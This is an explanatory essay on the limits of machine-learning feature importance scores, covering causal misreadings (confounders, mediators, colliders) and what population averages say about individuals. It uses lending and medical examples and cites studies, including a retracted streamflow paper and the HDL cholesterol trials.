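If the outcome is X1 + X2 and the two features are independent, each with variance 1, then both have an importance of 1. In a second population where the standard deviation of X1 is half as large, its importance is 0.25, although its relationship to the outcome is the same. A bank that rejects most low-income applicants therefore reduces the importance of income among its borrowers. In the settings De Unánue and Sobrino describe, where decisions change the data, an estimate that was accurate for last year's population may be wrong for this year's.

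A feature's importance depends just as much on the choice of loss. Suppose half of all borrowers rent, and 30% of renters default, compared with 10% of owners. Whether or not the bank knows who rents, its most accurate yes-or-no prediction is that everyone will repay, which is right 80% of the time. Renting therefore has no importance for accuracy. But knowing who rents raises the chance of rating a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer from 50% to 66%, so renting has an importance of 0.16 on that measure.

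A feature's LOCO also depends on the other features. If the bank buys a second credit score that duplicates its first, the LOCO of the first falls to zero, though the borrowers have not changed.

Importance can depend on these choices without being an artefact of the algorithm. An unemployment rate also depends on the country, the month and the definition of unemployment, but it is still a fact about the labour market. Thesis X is right that a ranking from one fitted model, reported without a population, loss or interval, is at best a rough estimate of such a fact. Even a perfect estimate of income's importance would show only how much worse a bank's predictions would be without knowing a borrower's income, not what would happen if the borrower earned more.

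## Why an important feature need not be a cause

A bank that finds income at the top of its ranking may conclude that higher incomes would reduce defaults. This conclusion requires two inferences. The first is that because the model relies on income, income is associated with default among real borrowers. The second is that because of this association, changing a borrower's income would change the chance of default.

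Disagreements between algorithms mainly cast doubt on whether a model's feature rankings hold for the population. Even with unlimited data and identical rankings from every algorithm, a feature associated with an outcome may not affect it. Thesis X attributes the gap between a score and the world to the algorithm, but the algorithm does not cause the gap in such cases.

### How often researchers take both steps

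*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the outcome itself, not only about the model's predictions. Papers that did this typically took a positive SHAP value to mean that a feature promotes the outcome, or offered policymakers a feature ranking as a guide to improving the outcome. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

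To test such readings, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. For each dataset, they picked the most accurate of several kinds of model and compared its explanations with the formula that had generated the outcome. The explanations often looked reasonable on average, but some got the direction or relative strength of features' effects badly wrong, even when the model predicted well. Correlation between features was the main reason for these errors. Explanations were more reliable when equally accurate models agreed on them.

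These simulations mainly test the step from the model to the population. The formula used only features that were also available to the model, so no hidden variable could create a misleading association, as one could in real data.

### A subscription service with known causes

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers who could renew a subscription. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew the true effect of every feature. They trained XGBoost to predict renewal from eight features, but withheld how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer ran into.

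The three features with the highest SHAP importance were the discount, advertising spending and the number of bugs reported. All three are misleading as guides to action:

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the model | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | small increase | decrease | hidden confounder |
| Bugs reported | none | increase | hidden confounder |
| Advertising | none | increase | measured confounders |
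| Sales calls | increase | increase, but too small | mediator |
| Regional economy | increase | increase of about the right size | no difference |

A confounder is something that affects both the feature and the outcome. Here the confounder is the customer's need for the product. It raises the chance of renewal, and it also lowers the discount because the sales team offers larger discounts to customers who seem uninterested. In the simulation's code, going from no discount to the maximum of 50% adds 0.175 to the log-odds of renewal, while one extra unit of need, roughly a standard deviation, adds 1.26. Customers with large discounts therefore renew less often, although the discount itself slightly raises the chance of renewal.

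Customers' need for the product also explains why bug reports predict renewal. Those who need it more use it more, run into more bugs and report more of the ones they find. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal slightly less likely, but the model predicts more renewals for customers who report more bugs.

Two features in the model's data confound the relationship between advertising and renewal. The company spends more on advertising to heavy users and to customers with a recent upgrade, and both groups tend to renew anyway. Advertising has no effect on renewal, but the amount spent combines information about two real causes in a single number. XGBoost is designed to favour simple models, so it favours a feature like that.

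The errors about advertising and discounts arise at different steps. Advertising adds no information about renewal once an analyst knows a customer's usage and last upgrade, so its LOCO importance under an ideal model would be zero. The importance XGBoost gives it is therefore wrong as a description of the population. The discount does add information, because it reveals something about the customer's hidden need. An ideal model would use it too, so a better algorithm or data on more customers would not correct the misleading sign.

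The model's pattern for the regional economy matches the true effect because the economy varies independently of all the other causes of renewal, measured or hidden.

### What double machine learning can and cannot repair

Dillon and colleagues then tried double machine learning, a method for estimating the effect of one feature while adjusting for others. For advertising, it works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spending from the possible confounders.
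2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Test whether the part of advertising that the first model failed to predict is related to the part of renewal that the other failed to predict.

If advertising caused renewals, customers who received more of it than expected should have renewed more often than expected. They did not, and the method correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

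For the discount, the same method estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is positive. Need for the product was not among the measured features, so adjusting for all of them left much of its influence in place. Adjusting for measured features can't reliably solve this problem. A company could instead offer discounts at random. If it can't do that, it may still find partial randomness to use, such as a discount that applies only above a spending threshold, since customers just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike.

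Sales calls raise a different problem, because part of their effect passes through another feature, interactions with the customer. A variable that transmits a cause's effect in this way is called a mediator. By the formulas in the code, each call adds about 0.27 to the log-odds of renewal. Of this, 0.035 is direct, 0.105 comes from the additional interaction, and 0.126 comes from an increase in the customer's need for the product. Interactions nearly duplicate sales calls, with a correlation of 0.94, so XGBoost assigned most of the importance to interactions.

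Double machine learning would not recover the full effect of a call if the analyst adjusted for interactions, because the adjustment would remove the 0.105. The solution is to leave interactions out. A model trained on sales calls alone came closer to the true effect. Using calls alone works here because the simulation assigned them at random.

An analyst therefore has to adjust for confounders and leave out mediators, but the two can look the same in the data. Dillon and colleagues recommend adjusting when in doubt, arguing that unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split real effects, while a missing adjustment tends to create false ones. That advice is unsafe, because adjusting for the wrong variable can also create a false association or reverse a real one.

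### How a common effect reverses a sign

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with a blood test for diabetes. A patient has ignored the doctor's instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose reading, G, depends on the carbohydrates eaten, C, and on whether the patient has diabetes, Y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. From these assumptions, the exact chance of diabetes given both features is

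P(Y = 1 | G, C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4·(G − 0.4·C − 109.3)))

For a glucose reading of 135, the formula gives these results:

| Carbohydrates eaten | Chance of diabetes |
|---|---|
| 40 | 98% |
| 60 | 66% |
| 80 | 7% |

A large breakfast offers another explanation for a high glucose reading, so the doctor has less reason to suspect diabetes. Breakfast therefore appears to protect against the disease, although it only helps explain the reading. Glucose is a collider, a common effect of two variables (here breakfast and diabetes), and holding a collider fixed can create an association between its causes. Breakfast is called a suppressor here because it helps the prediction only by removing irrelevant variation from the glucose reading.

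The SHAP values reflect this association. For a patient with a reading of 135 and a carbohydrate intake of 80, revealing glucose first raises the predicted chance from 15% to 37%, and revealing breakfast then lowers it to 7%. Revealing breakfast first leaves the chance at 15%, and revealing glucose then lowers it to 7%. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives about +7 points for glucose and about −15 for breakfast.

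Breakfast's negative score does not come from an error in the algorithm. The formula gives the best possible prediction, so any flexible algorithm will approach it with enough data and still give breakfast a negative score. Breakfast is also important in the algorithm-independent sense, since predictions get worse without it.

To remove the misleading score, Martin and Haufe change how the Shapley calculation treats the other features. The usual version measures how much breakfast adds for patients whose glucose was observed to be 135. Their version measures how much it adds if someone had set glucose to 135 by intervention, for instance with an infusion. A glucose level set this way doesn't depend on diabetes or breakfast, so it provides no evidence of diabetes for breakfast to explain away, and breakfast scores zero. Glucose keeps its +7 points because nothing in this example influences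 breakfast, so setting breakfast has the same consequences as observing it.

This calculation requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. An algorithm can recover the graph from data alone in special cases, but not in general. Martin and Haufe used such an algorithm on 3,000 simulated linear systems with a suitable kind of noise, and interventions removed the distortion where the other feature acted mainly as a collider. They also assume no hidden confounders, an assumption that fails for the discount.

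The corrected scores no longer account for the prediction, because they add up to +7 while the patient's predicted chance is about 8 points below average. The scores also do not estimate effects. Glucose scores highly because diabetes raises it, but lowering a patient's glucose before the test would not remove the disease. A stricter variant, do-Shapley, counts only effects on the outcome and gives both features a score of zero.

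In another simulation, the distortion affects a real cause. A high body-mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise two blood-sugar measurements. Among people with the same measurements, a high BMI partly accounts for their blood sugar, so diabetes is less likely. The ordinary Shapley values therefore made a high BMI look protective, while the corrected ones showed that it raised the risk. Following the advice to adjust when in doubt would have meant adjusting for the blood-sugar measurements and getting the direction of the effect wrong.

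Scoring each feature by itself would avoid colliders, but it would miss features that are informative only in combination, like the two coins in the "exclusive or" example.

### Revenue explained by price

A feature can also be important because it is part of the outcome's definition. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (Gupta and De, 2026) ranks possible causes of business outcomes by combining eleven methods, including regression, SHAP and tests of whether one variable's past predicts another's future. If price and sales volume are among the candidates for revenue, they rise to the top of the list simply because revenue equals price times volume.

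In a simulation built to show the problem, these two arithmetic pairs ranked first and second, so only one of the top three pairs was a real effect. Once Gupta and De removed them, all three were real. The share of real effects in the top five stayed at 60%, so the correction improved only the top of the list. Agreement between methods could not have exposed the error, because the relationship they detected is exact. To spot it, an analyst has to know how the company calculates revenue.

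Price affects revenue, but multiplying price by volume does not show by how much, because volume also depends on price. Suppose a shop sells 100 units at $10. Raising the price to $11 would increase revenue from $1,000 to $1,100 if volume stayed the same, but if sales fell to 85 units, revenue would fall to $935. Volume is a mediator, and a model that includes it scores price as if a price change had no effect on sales.

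### A retracted claim about forests and rivers

In 2019, Jaivime Evaristo and Jeffrey McDonnell published a paper in *Nature* on how clearing forests affects rivers. Using a boosted-tree model, they concluded that the change in streamflow depends mainly on how much water the landscape can store. Kirchner, Berghuijs and colleagues (2020) found this puzzling, since much of that storage may lie below the reach of tree roots, and re-examined the model's ranking of features in *Streamflow response to forest management*.

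The top position of storage depended on one of the 161 clearing experiments, the Lemon catchment in Australia. Its potential storage was 15 metres, more than twice the next-highest value. The scoring method varied each feature evenly across its whole range, so half of the storage values it tried were above 7.5 metres, although only 0.6% of the experiments had values that high. Kirchner and colleagues recalculated the ranking of the seven features in other ways:

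| How the method varied the features | Rank of storage with Lemon | Rank of storage without Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| evenly across the range | 1 | 2 |
| according to their real distribution | 4 | 3 |
| according to their real distribution and correlations | 5 | 5 |

In every version except the original, the most important feature was potential evapotranspiration, a measure of how much water the climate could draw from the land.

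The model and the data also had problems. When Kirchner and colleagues held out a fifth of the experiments, the clearing model typically explained 5% to 11% of the variance in them, depending on the test, compared with 45% to 61% in the training data. About half of the database entries they checked contained substantial errors. The entry for Lemon gave a 632% increase in streamflow, but the original measurements implied 55%.

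Evaristo and McDonnell retracted the paper. Their notice, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper on dramatic increases in streamflow from deforestation* (2020), cites the data errors, an assumption that whole continents had started out fully forested, and doubts about the model's validation. It does not mention the importance ranking.

The correction therefore concerns the inference from the model to the population. It showed that the data did not support storage as the leading predictor, but storage may still have an effect, and Kirchner and colleagues agree that underground conditions deserve study. A separate critique by Ryan Teuling and Anne Hoek van Dijke, summarised in Wageningen University & Research's *Forest age and water yield*, pointed out that the seven features left out well-known influences on streamflow, a problem that better scoring could not solve.

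### A reliable predictor that failed as a target

The other step failed in the case of HDL cholesterol, often called "good cholesterol". The evidence came from conventional statistics rather than machine learning, but the inference was the same. According to *High-Density Lipoprotein Function and Dysfunction in Health and Disease*, the Framingham Heart Study followed 2,815 people for 12 years and found that low HDL predicted heart disease independently of other risk factors. Other large studies replicated the result, so the association was not peculiar to one dataset or model. Drug companies then developed treatments to raise HDL.

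Genetic studies made it possible to check for confounding, because people inherit variants that raise HDL largely independently of how they live. *CANHEART* reports that in observational data, each additional standard deviation of HDL was associated with 38% lower odds of a heart attack. When the same difference was due to genes, the odds were only 7% lower, with a 95% interval from 32% lower to 26% higher. That interval is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one as large as 38%.

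Trials directly tested the effect of raising HDL. The drug dalcetrapib raises HDL by 30% and leaves LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, unchanged. In a trial of 15,871 patients described in *The Role of Emerging Risk Factors in Cardiovascular Outcomes*, it had no effect on cardiovascular events over 2.6 years. A related drug, anacetrapib, did reduce heart disease, but *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* reports that researchers attributed the benefit to lower LDL. The same paper calls the genetic evidence on HDL inconclusive. Raising HDL with these drugs therefore did not bring the benefit that the association had suggested, although HDL remains useful for predicting who will fall ill.

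### When a ranking supports a causal claim

LDL cholesterol also predicts heart disease, and trials of several classes of LDL-lowering drugs confirmed that it is a cause. A list of strong predictors can therefore be a good place to look for causes, even if some turn out not to be causes. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses that other methods then test.

How often important features turn out to be causes will vary by field. In *Surgery duration*, a study that predicts how long operations take, four of the ten most important features had a statistically significant estimated effect. Ranking the features by effect gave a different order from ranking them by importance, but the directions agreed. The effects were estimates, and a non-significant result does not prove that a feature has no effect. *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and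 explainable AI* used simulated life histories with known causes and found that SHAP values sometimes revealed the causal pattern and sometimes bore little resemblance to it.

Agreement between methods is evidence that a feature is relevant to prediction, but it can't rule out a hidden confounder, the explanation that makes the discount misleading. In one of Gupta and De's simulations, 18 of the 570 possible cause-outcome pairs were real. Over 20 runs, all of the top five pairs in their combined ranking were real, as were an average of 96% of the top ten. The lasso alone did about as well, so the main advantage of combining methods is that the analyst need not know in advance which one suits the data. Gupta and De acknowledge that a hidden confounder can cause errors in all eleven methods at once.

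An analyst can read an association as an effect if some further assumptions hold. No unmeasured variable can influence both the feature and the outcome, and the model must include any measured confounders. The model must also leave out common effects of the feature and the outcome, as well as mediators if the analyst wants the total effect. Random assignment of the feature satisfies the assumption about confounders, but an analyst can still bias the estimate by adjusting for something that happened after assignment.

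Even when a feature is a cause, its importance depends on how much it varies as well as on the size of its effect. A discount that is the same for nearly every customer has almost no importance for prediction, even if customers would respond strongly to a larger one.

Many applied papers now warn that an important feature need not be a cause. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a 2026 study of fertility treatment, cautions that the high importance of embryo quality is not evidence that changing it would raise the chance of a live birth. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* gives a similar warning about predictors of cognitive decline, but then links modifiable features in its ranking, such as walking speed, to interventions from existing guidelines. Those interventions may be worthwhile if trials support them, but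 the ranking adds no support, because slow walking could be an early sign of the decline rather than a cause.

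## What a population average says about one person

Thesis X also objects that a global importance score is an average over a population, while an official decides about one person. Even when a model is exactly right, the average can hide most of what matters to some people in that population.

### A rare feature with a large effect

Suppose a borrower's risk of default is

risk = 0.1 + 0.2·A + 0.6·B

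where A and B are independent yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0. Half of all borrowers have A, which might be renting a home, and 5% have B, which might be a recent bankruptcy. The average risk is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.23. A model that reproduces this formula gives the following SHAP values, in percentage points:

| Borrower has | Share of borrowers | Predicted risk | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
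|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 47.5% | 10% | −10 | −3 |
| A only | 47.5% | 30% | +10 | −3 |
| B only | 2.5% | 70% | −10 | +57 |
| both | 2.5% | 90% | +10 | +57 |

The mean absolute SHAP value is 10 points for A and 0.05 × 57 + 0.95 × 3 = 5.7 points for B, so A ranks first. But for the one borrower in 20 who has B, B contributes 57 points, while A adds or subtracts only 10.

The ranking comes out this way because the score combines the size of an effect with how common the feature is. For a yes-or-no feature that adds β to the risk and occurs in a share p of the population, independently of the rest,

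mean absolute SHAP = 2·β·p·(1 − p)

B's effect is three times as large as A's, but its p(1 − p) is about a fifth as large. If the share of borrowers with B rose to 9.2%, B would rank above A, even though neither feature's effect on anyone's risk would have changed.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a drug raises the risk of a fall from 40% to 60% in half of patients and lowers it from 40% to 20% in the rest. If everyone took the drug, the overall risk would stay at 40%. The average effect is zero, even though the drug changes every patient's risk by 20 percentage points.

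If half the patients take the drug and the data record each patient's type, the drug's SHAP value is +5 or −5 points for every patient, because the Shapley rule assigns the rest of the effect to the type. The mean absolute value of 5 points shows that the model uses information about the drug, but not that the drug harms half the patients. Averaging the signed values doesn't help, because in these examples the average is zero for every feature, including A and B. If the data do not record the type, the best model predicts 40% for everyone, so the drug has no importance under permutation, LOCO or SHAP, even in the local scores.

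### Other ways to summarise local scores

The mean absolute SHAP value is the default summary in popular software. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021), a study from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, compared it with three alternatives: the range between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values; the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves out extreme cases; and the share of people for whom the feature is among the top three.

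The table gives these summaries and the mean square for A and B. Because there are only two features, it reports how often each ranks first rather than how often each ranks in the top three.

| Summary | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean absolute value | 10 | 5.7 | A |
| mean square | 100 | 171 | B |
| range | 20 | 60 | B |
| typical range | 20 | 0 or 60 | depends on B's exact share |
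| share of borrowers for whom it contributes most | 95% | 5% | A |

B's typical range is 0 if slightly fewer than 5% of borrowers have B and 60 if slightly more than 5% do. The mean squared contribution weights large contributions more heavily, and in this example it equals the LOCO importance under squared loss. LOCO and mean absolute SHAP therefore rank the two features in opposite orders, even though the model is perfect and the features are independent.

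Okeson and colleagues found similar changes in real data. In a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns at least $50,000, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, ahead of hours worked per week (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. So the mean can also rank a feature that matters for few people above one that matters for more, the reverse of what happened to B.

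All ten developers in the researchers' preliminary interviews used rankings by mean absolute value in their work. Seven of them then examined a model for about an hour, first with that ranking alone and then with all four rankings. Five treated disagreements between the rankings as something to investigate. One traced the high rank of capital gain to outliers. Another, working with a mortality model, found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and probably reflects missing or mistyped values.

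The developers also became less sure that they understood the model, and worried about how long the comparison would take. Okeson and colleagues had hoped to reduce overconfidence, so they see the added doubt as a benefit. That is reasonable, but they did not measure whether the developers' later answers were more accurate.

### From a subgroup to a person

A bank could avoid the problem with B by reporting importance separately for borrowers who have B. But people within a subgroup also differ from one another, so their average importance may not describe any of them.

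MATILDA's *Ecological fallacy*, a page on a Utrecht University website about research methods, gives the example of a survey in which about 1% of teenagers report a panic attack in the past two weeks. A few teenagers may have frequent attacks while most never have one, so 1% is not necessarily each teenager's chance of an attack in any two weeks. Over a year of 26 two-week periods, about 23% of teenagers would have at least one attack if each had an independent 1% chance per period, but only 1% would if the same teenagers had an attack every period.

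Researchers can distinguish these cases by surveying the same teenagers again, but a bank sees only one outcome for each loan. Among borrowers with A but not B, 30% default. Each of these borrowers may have a 30% risk, or 30% of them may be certain to default for reasons that nobody recorded. Both possibilities produce the same data, best model and SHAP values.

An average also may not hold for most members of a group. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* notes that people with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average. But when researchers followed 30 individuals over time, the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

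### Which group a person belongs to

Suppose a side effect of a drug occurs in 1 in 100 patients. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2016) examines what anyone can infer from such a figure about a particular patient. The difficulty is that every person belongs to many groups, and the frequency differs between them. A borrower with both A and B belongs to at least four:

| Group | Share who default |
|---|---|
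| all borrowers | 23% |
| borrowers with A | 33% |
| borrowers with B | 80% |
| borrowers with both | 90% |

All four figures are correct. The question of which one applies to the borrower is known in philosophy as the reference-class problem. Using more information seems better, but there is always more to add, such as her job, her health or her family's savings. Eventually the group contains only her, and its default rate is either 0% or 100%, which nobody can know until the loan ends. On one view, she therefore has no single probability of default as an individual.

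In practice, the bank has to decide anyway, and it has to choose a group. If it ignores A and B, it is using the group of all borrowers, whose risk is 23%. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist, which here gives a risk of 90%.

The amount of data limits how narrow that group can be. Of 1,000 borrowers, about 25 have both A and B, so the estimate of 90% has a standard error of 6 points. Splitting them evenly on three more features would leave about three people in each group, too few for a useful estimate. A model avoids this problem by using data from other groups. For example, an additive model assumes that A adds 20 points whether or not a borrower has B, so its estimate for borrowers with both features draws on data from those with only one. The choice of algorithm therefore affects the reference-class problem too, because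 the model class partly determines whose outcomes count as evidence about whom.

This also limits the objection in Thesis X. A predicted risk of 90% is itself an average over similar people, so anyone who rejects importance scores only because they are averages must also reject the prediction. A better reason to reject the global importance of B here is that it averages over all borrowers, 95% of whom don't have B, while the prediction for this borrower comes from people who share her recorded features.

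The available groups also depend on what an institution chooses to record. In *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) argue that any fixed list of features describes some people better than others. They propose asking people which facts are relevant to their case, keeping the facts that enough people mention, and telling each person how well the final list covers their case.

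This procedure tends to drop rare features such as B. If the institution kept only facts that at least 10% of people mention, it would drop B and predict a risk of 33% instead of 90% for a borrower with both features. Elstner and Potthast acknowledge this conflict and recommend setting a minimum level of coverage. They have tried the method only on synthetic data. It also assumes that people report truthfully, but a loan applicant with a recent bankruptcy would have an obvious reason not to mention it.

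### Differences between people and changes within one person

Even a pattern that holds across all kinds of people may not describe what happens when one of them changes. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they have more practice, but any one typist makes more errors when she speeds up.

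A survey that observes each typist once mixes the two patterns. Hamaker, in *cross sectional correlation*, explains how the correlation in such a survey relates to the correlation for a single person. In the simplest case, stable differences between people account for the same share s of the variation in speed and in errors, and the pattern within each person is the same. Then

correlation in the survey = s × correlation between people's averages + (1 − s) × correlation within a person

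If s is 0.8, the correlation between people's averages is −0.8, and the correlation within each person is +0.5, then the survey gives a correlation of 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.54, which is negative even though the correlation is positive for every typist.

To find out how common such differences are, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus reanalysed six datasets with repeated measurements of mood or heart rhythm. The number of people in the analyses ranged from 63 to 535. In one dataset, 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days. The researchers used the same answers in two ways. They calculated a correlation over time for each person, and they also calculated correlations across the whole group at single points in time. The table gives the average results for five pairs of variables:

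| Pair of variables | Correlation across people | Correlation within a person | Standard deviation of the within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 | −0.35 | 0.22 |
| positive and negative mood, in people with personality disorders | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

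The average correlations agreed in four of the nine comparisons in the study and differed in the other five. Individuals also varied widely around the averages. The correlation between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another, so a therapist who expected every patient's mood to worsen along with their worry would be wrong about some of them.

The paper's best-known result is that the correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between the group snapshots. (The abstract calls this a ratio of variances, but the figures are standard deviations.) The ratio is hard to interpret because each snapshot estimates a correlation for the whole group, so the spread between snapshots partly reflects sampling error, which shrinks as the group grows. With 78 people and a correlation of 0.71, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation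 of about 0.06, close to the observed 0.08. With 7,800 people it would produce about 0.006, and the ratio could be far larger even if individuals varied just as much.

Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia, in *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan*, point to instability over time in the group estimates. That is another reason for the snapshots to differ, but their spread still doesn't measure how much people differ. The individual correlations alone are better evidence. With about 130 answers per person, chance would give the correlation between mood and worry a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 across people, but it was 0.22. It was still 0.21 after the researchers removed the influence of each answer on the next ones.

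The same problem can affect predictive models. *The relationship between linguistic expression in blog content and symptoms of depression* describes models that predicted bloggers' symptoms from their writing. The predictions correlated with symptoms across people, but when the models were used to track each person over time, the correlations were scattered around zero. For anxiety, the average correlation was negative among people with at least ten assessments. A feature that was important in these models could therefore help to identify which bloggers were anxious without showing when any of them was getting worse.

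In brain research, an association found across people can reverse within one person. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 children and adolescents who had to press a button quickly but hold back when a stop signal appeared (*Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*). Those who could stop faster tended to have more activity in several frontal and parietal regions. Within one person, however, these regions were more active on the trials where stopping took longer.

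The within-person pattern also differed between subgroups. Mistry and colleagues separated participants who responded adaptively, by increasingly expecting a stop signal after a run of trials without one, from those who expected it less. In half of the brain networks, stopping time had opposite associations with activity in the two subgroups. The associations were generally weak, and the researchers had to infer stopping times with a computational model because these times cannot be observed directly. But reaction times, which they could measure, also showed reversals between people and within them.

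### When an average does carry over

MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology* explains that results transfer freely between a population and a person when a process is ergodic, meaning that one person followed over time shows the same statistical pattern as many people observed at once. According to Mistry and colleagues, this requires everyone to follow the same statistical model and that model to stay the same over time.

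The first condition can fail without the average showing it. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, discusses a correlation of 0.34 between marital conflict and antisocial behaviour. Conflict may lead to antisocial behaviour in some couples, antisocial behaviour may lead to conflict in others, and the two may be unrelated in the rest, though researchers usually ask which single explanation is correct. Hunter, Fisher and Geier use simulations to show that processes within people can be independent of differences between people.

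Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus conclude that group results apply to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried reply in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that this condition is too strict. People who differ in known ways can still share a pattern once an analyst accounts for those differences. With several observations per typist, for instance, an analyst can subtract each typist's average speed and number of errors. If speeding up has the same effect on everyone's errors, the remaining variation shows that effect, even though the original data were far from ergodic.

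Adolf and Fried add that random assignment balances unmeasured differences, so a trial's result can apply to the average person if the effect is stable over time. But the average person may not exist. A perfect trial of the drug in the earlier example would correctly find no average effect on falls in the population, even though the drug affects every patient's chance of falling.

Doctors who apply a trial to a patient also have to decide which measure of the effect stays constant. *Ethno-racial categorisations for biomedical studies* describes a standard two-step model in which the doctor first extends the size of the effect from the trial to a wider population, then converts it into an expected change for one patient. Suppose a drug cut the risk of a heart attack from 20% to 10% in a trial. If the drug halves everyone's risk, a patient's risk of 4% would be expected to fall to 2%. The drug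 cannot lower this patient's risk by ten percentage points, so the ten-point reduction can't apply to everyone.

How much has to stay constant depends on the use:

- To apply an average effect to a subgroup, the effect must not depend on what defines the subgroup.
- To apply it to one member, people with the same recorded features must also respond in the same way.
- To predict what happens when that person changes, the effect must also be causal and stable over time.

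In the lending formula, B adds 60 points to anyone's predicted risk, so an analyst can apply that number to each borrower. B's importance score of 5.7 points does not describe any individual borrower, because B contributes −3 points for those without it and +57 for those with it.

Some questions can be answered without applying a population average to individuals. Lundh points out that research on populations is the right way to find out how common something is. A bank can use the average risk of 23% to decide how much money to set aside for losses, without working out what it means for any one borrower.

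### What local attribution can repair

The usual remedy is to give each person a local attribution instead of a global ranking. In the lending example, this solves the problem for a borrower with B, because the SHAP values rank B first. These values explain why the model's prediction for this borrower differs from its average prediction.

The answer depends on whose predictions make up the average. SHAP software compares each person with a background dataset, and someone has to choose it. For the borrower with both features and a predicted risk of 90%, the choice changes the explanation:

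| Comparison population | Its average prediction | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| all borrowers | 23% | +10 | +57 |
| borrowers with A | 33% | 0 | +57 |
| borrowers with B | 80% | +10 | 0 |
| borrowers with neither | 10% | +20 | +60 |

Each row accounts for the whole prediction, but B is the main reason in three rows and contributes nothing in the fourth. A specialist lender whose customers have all been bankrupt would get the third row if it used its own records. An applicant who wants to know why she was riskier than people who got a loan would need a comparison with those people. An explanation should therefore state the comparison population, just as a risk estimate should state its reference class.

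Local attributions also depend on the model. In the COMPAS data, for example, the features that mattered most for the same high-risk defendant differed between logistic regression and XGBoost. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez et al., 2025) shows that explanations can change even when the predictions don't. In one of its examples, a model identifies every case of pneumonia from chest X-rays alone. Adding a white blood cell count can't improve the predictions, but the new model may divide the importance between the two, so a doctor can no longer tell that the X-ray was enough.

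Cornelis and colleagues also prove that such a change can help some groups and harm others. They measure the quality of an explanation by whether the prediction stays the same when the model has only the top features, and whether it changes when those features are missing. In a case they construct, adding personal information leaves every group's predictions perfect but makes the explanations better for one group and worse for another. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, but it means that a bank can't check the quality of its explanations by checking its accuracy for each group.

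Local attribution also cannot supply information that the data lack. In the drug example without the patient's type, every patient's local score for the drug is zero, although the drug changes everyone's risk. A local score can also describe a prediction accurately but mislead about what would happen if the person changed. Suppose typists who are ten words per minute faster make one fewer error per page, but any one typist who speeds up by ten words per minute makes two more. In a model trained on many typists, each observed once at her usual speed, someone who types 20 words per minute faster than average would have a SHAP value of −2 errors for speed, which would account for her low error count. If she then sped up by another ten words per minute, the model would predict one fewer error, but she would make two more.

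## From an importance score to a decision about a person

A refused loan applicant may want to know why the bank refused her, what would make it approve her, or what would make her more likely to repay. These questions can have different answers, though it is easy to read a list of the most important features as an answer to any of them. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has a recent bankruptcy or an unpaid tax bill, and one applicant has both. Both are reasons for the refusal, but paying the bill would not change the decision, because the bankruptcy alone is enough. Paying it might still make her more or less able to repay a loan, but the model's rule contains no information about that.

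### Why the model refused

An explanation of a refusal is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves for that applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests of faithfulness can differ on which of two opposite explanations of the same prediction scores higher.

Two of these tests match those that Cornelis and colleagues used. Sufficiency keeps only the listed features, and comprehensiveness removes them. If the bank lists only the bankruptcy, its explanation passes the sufficiency test perfectly. But when the bankruptcy is removed, the unpaid bill still leads to a refusal, so the explanation does no better on comprehensiveness than one that lists a feature the model doesn't use.

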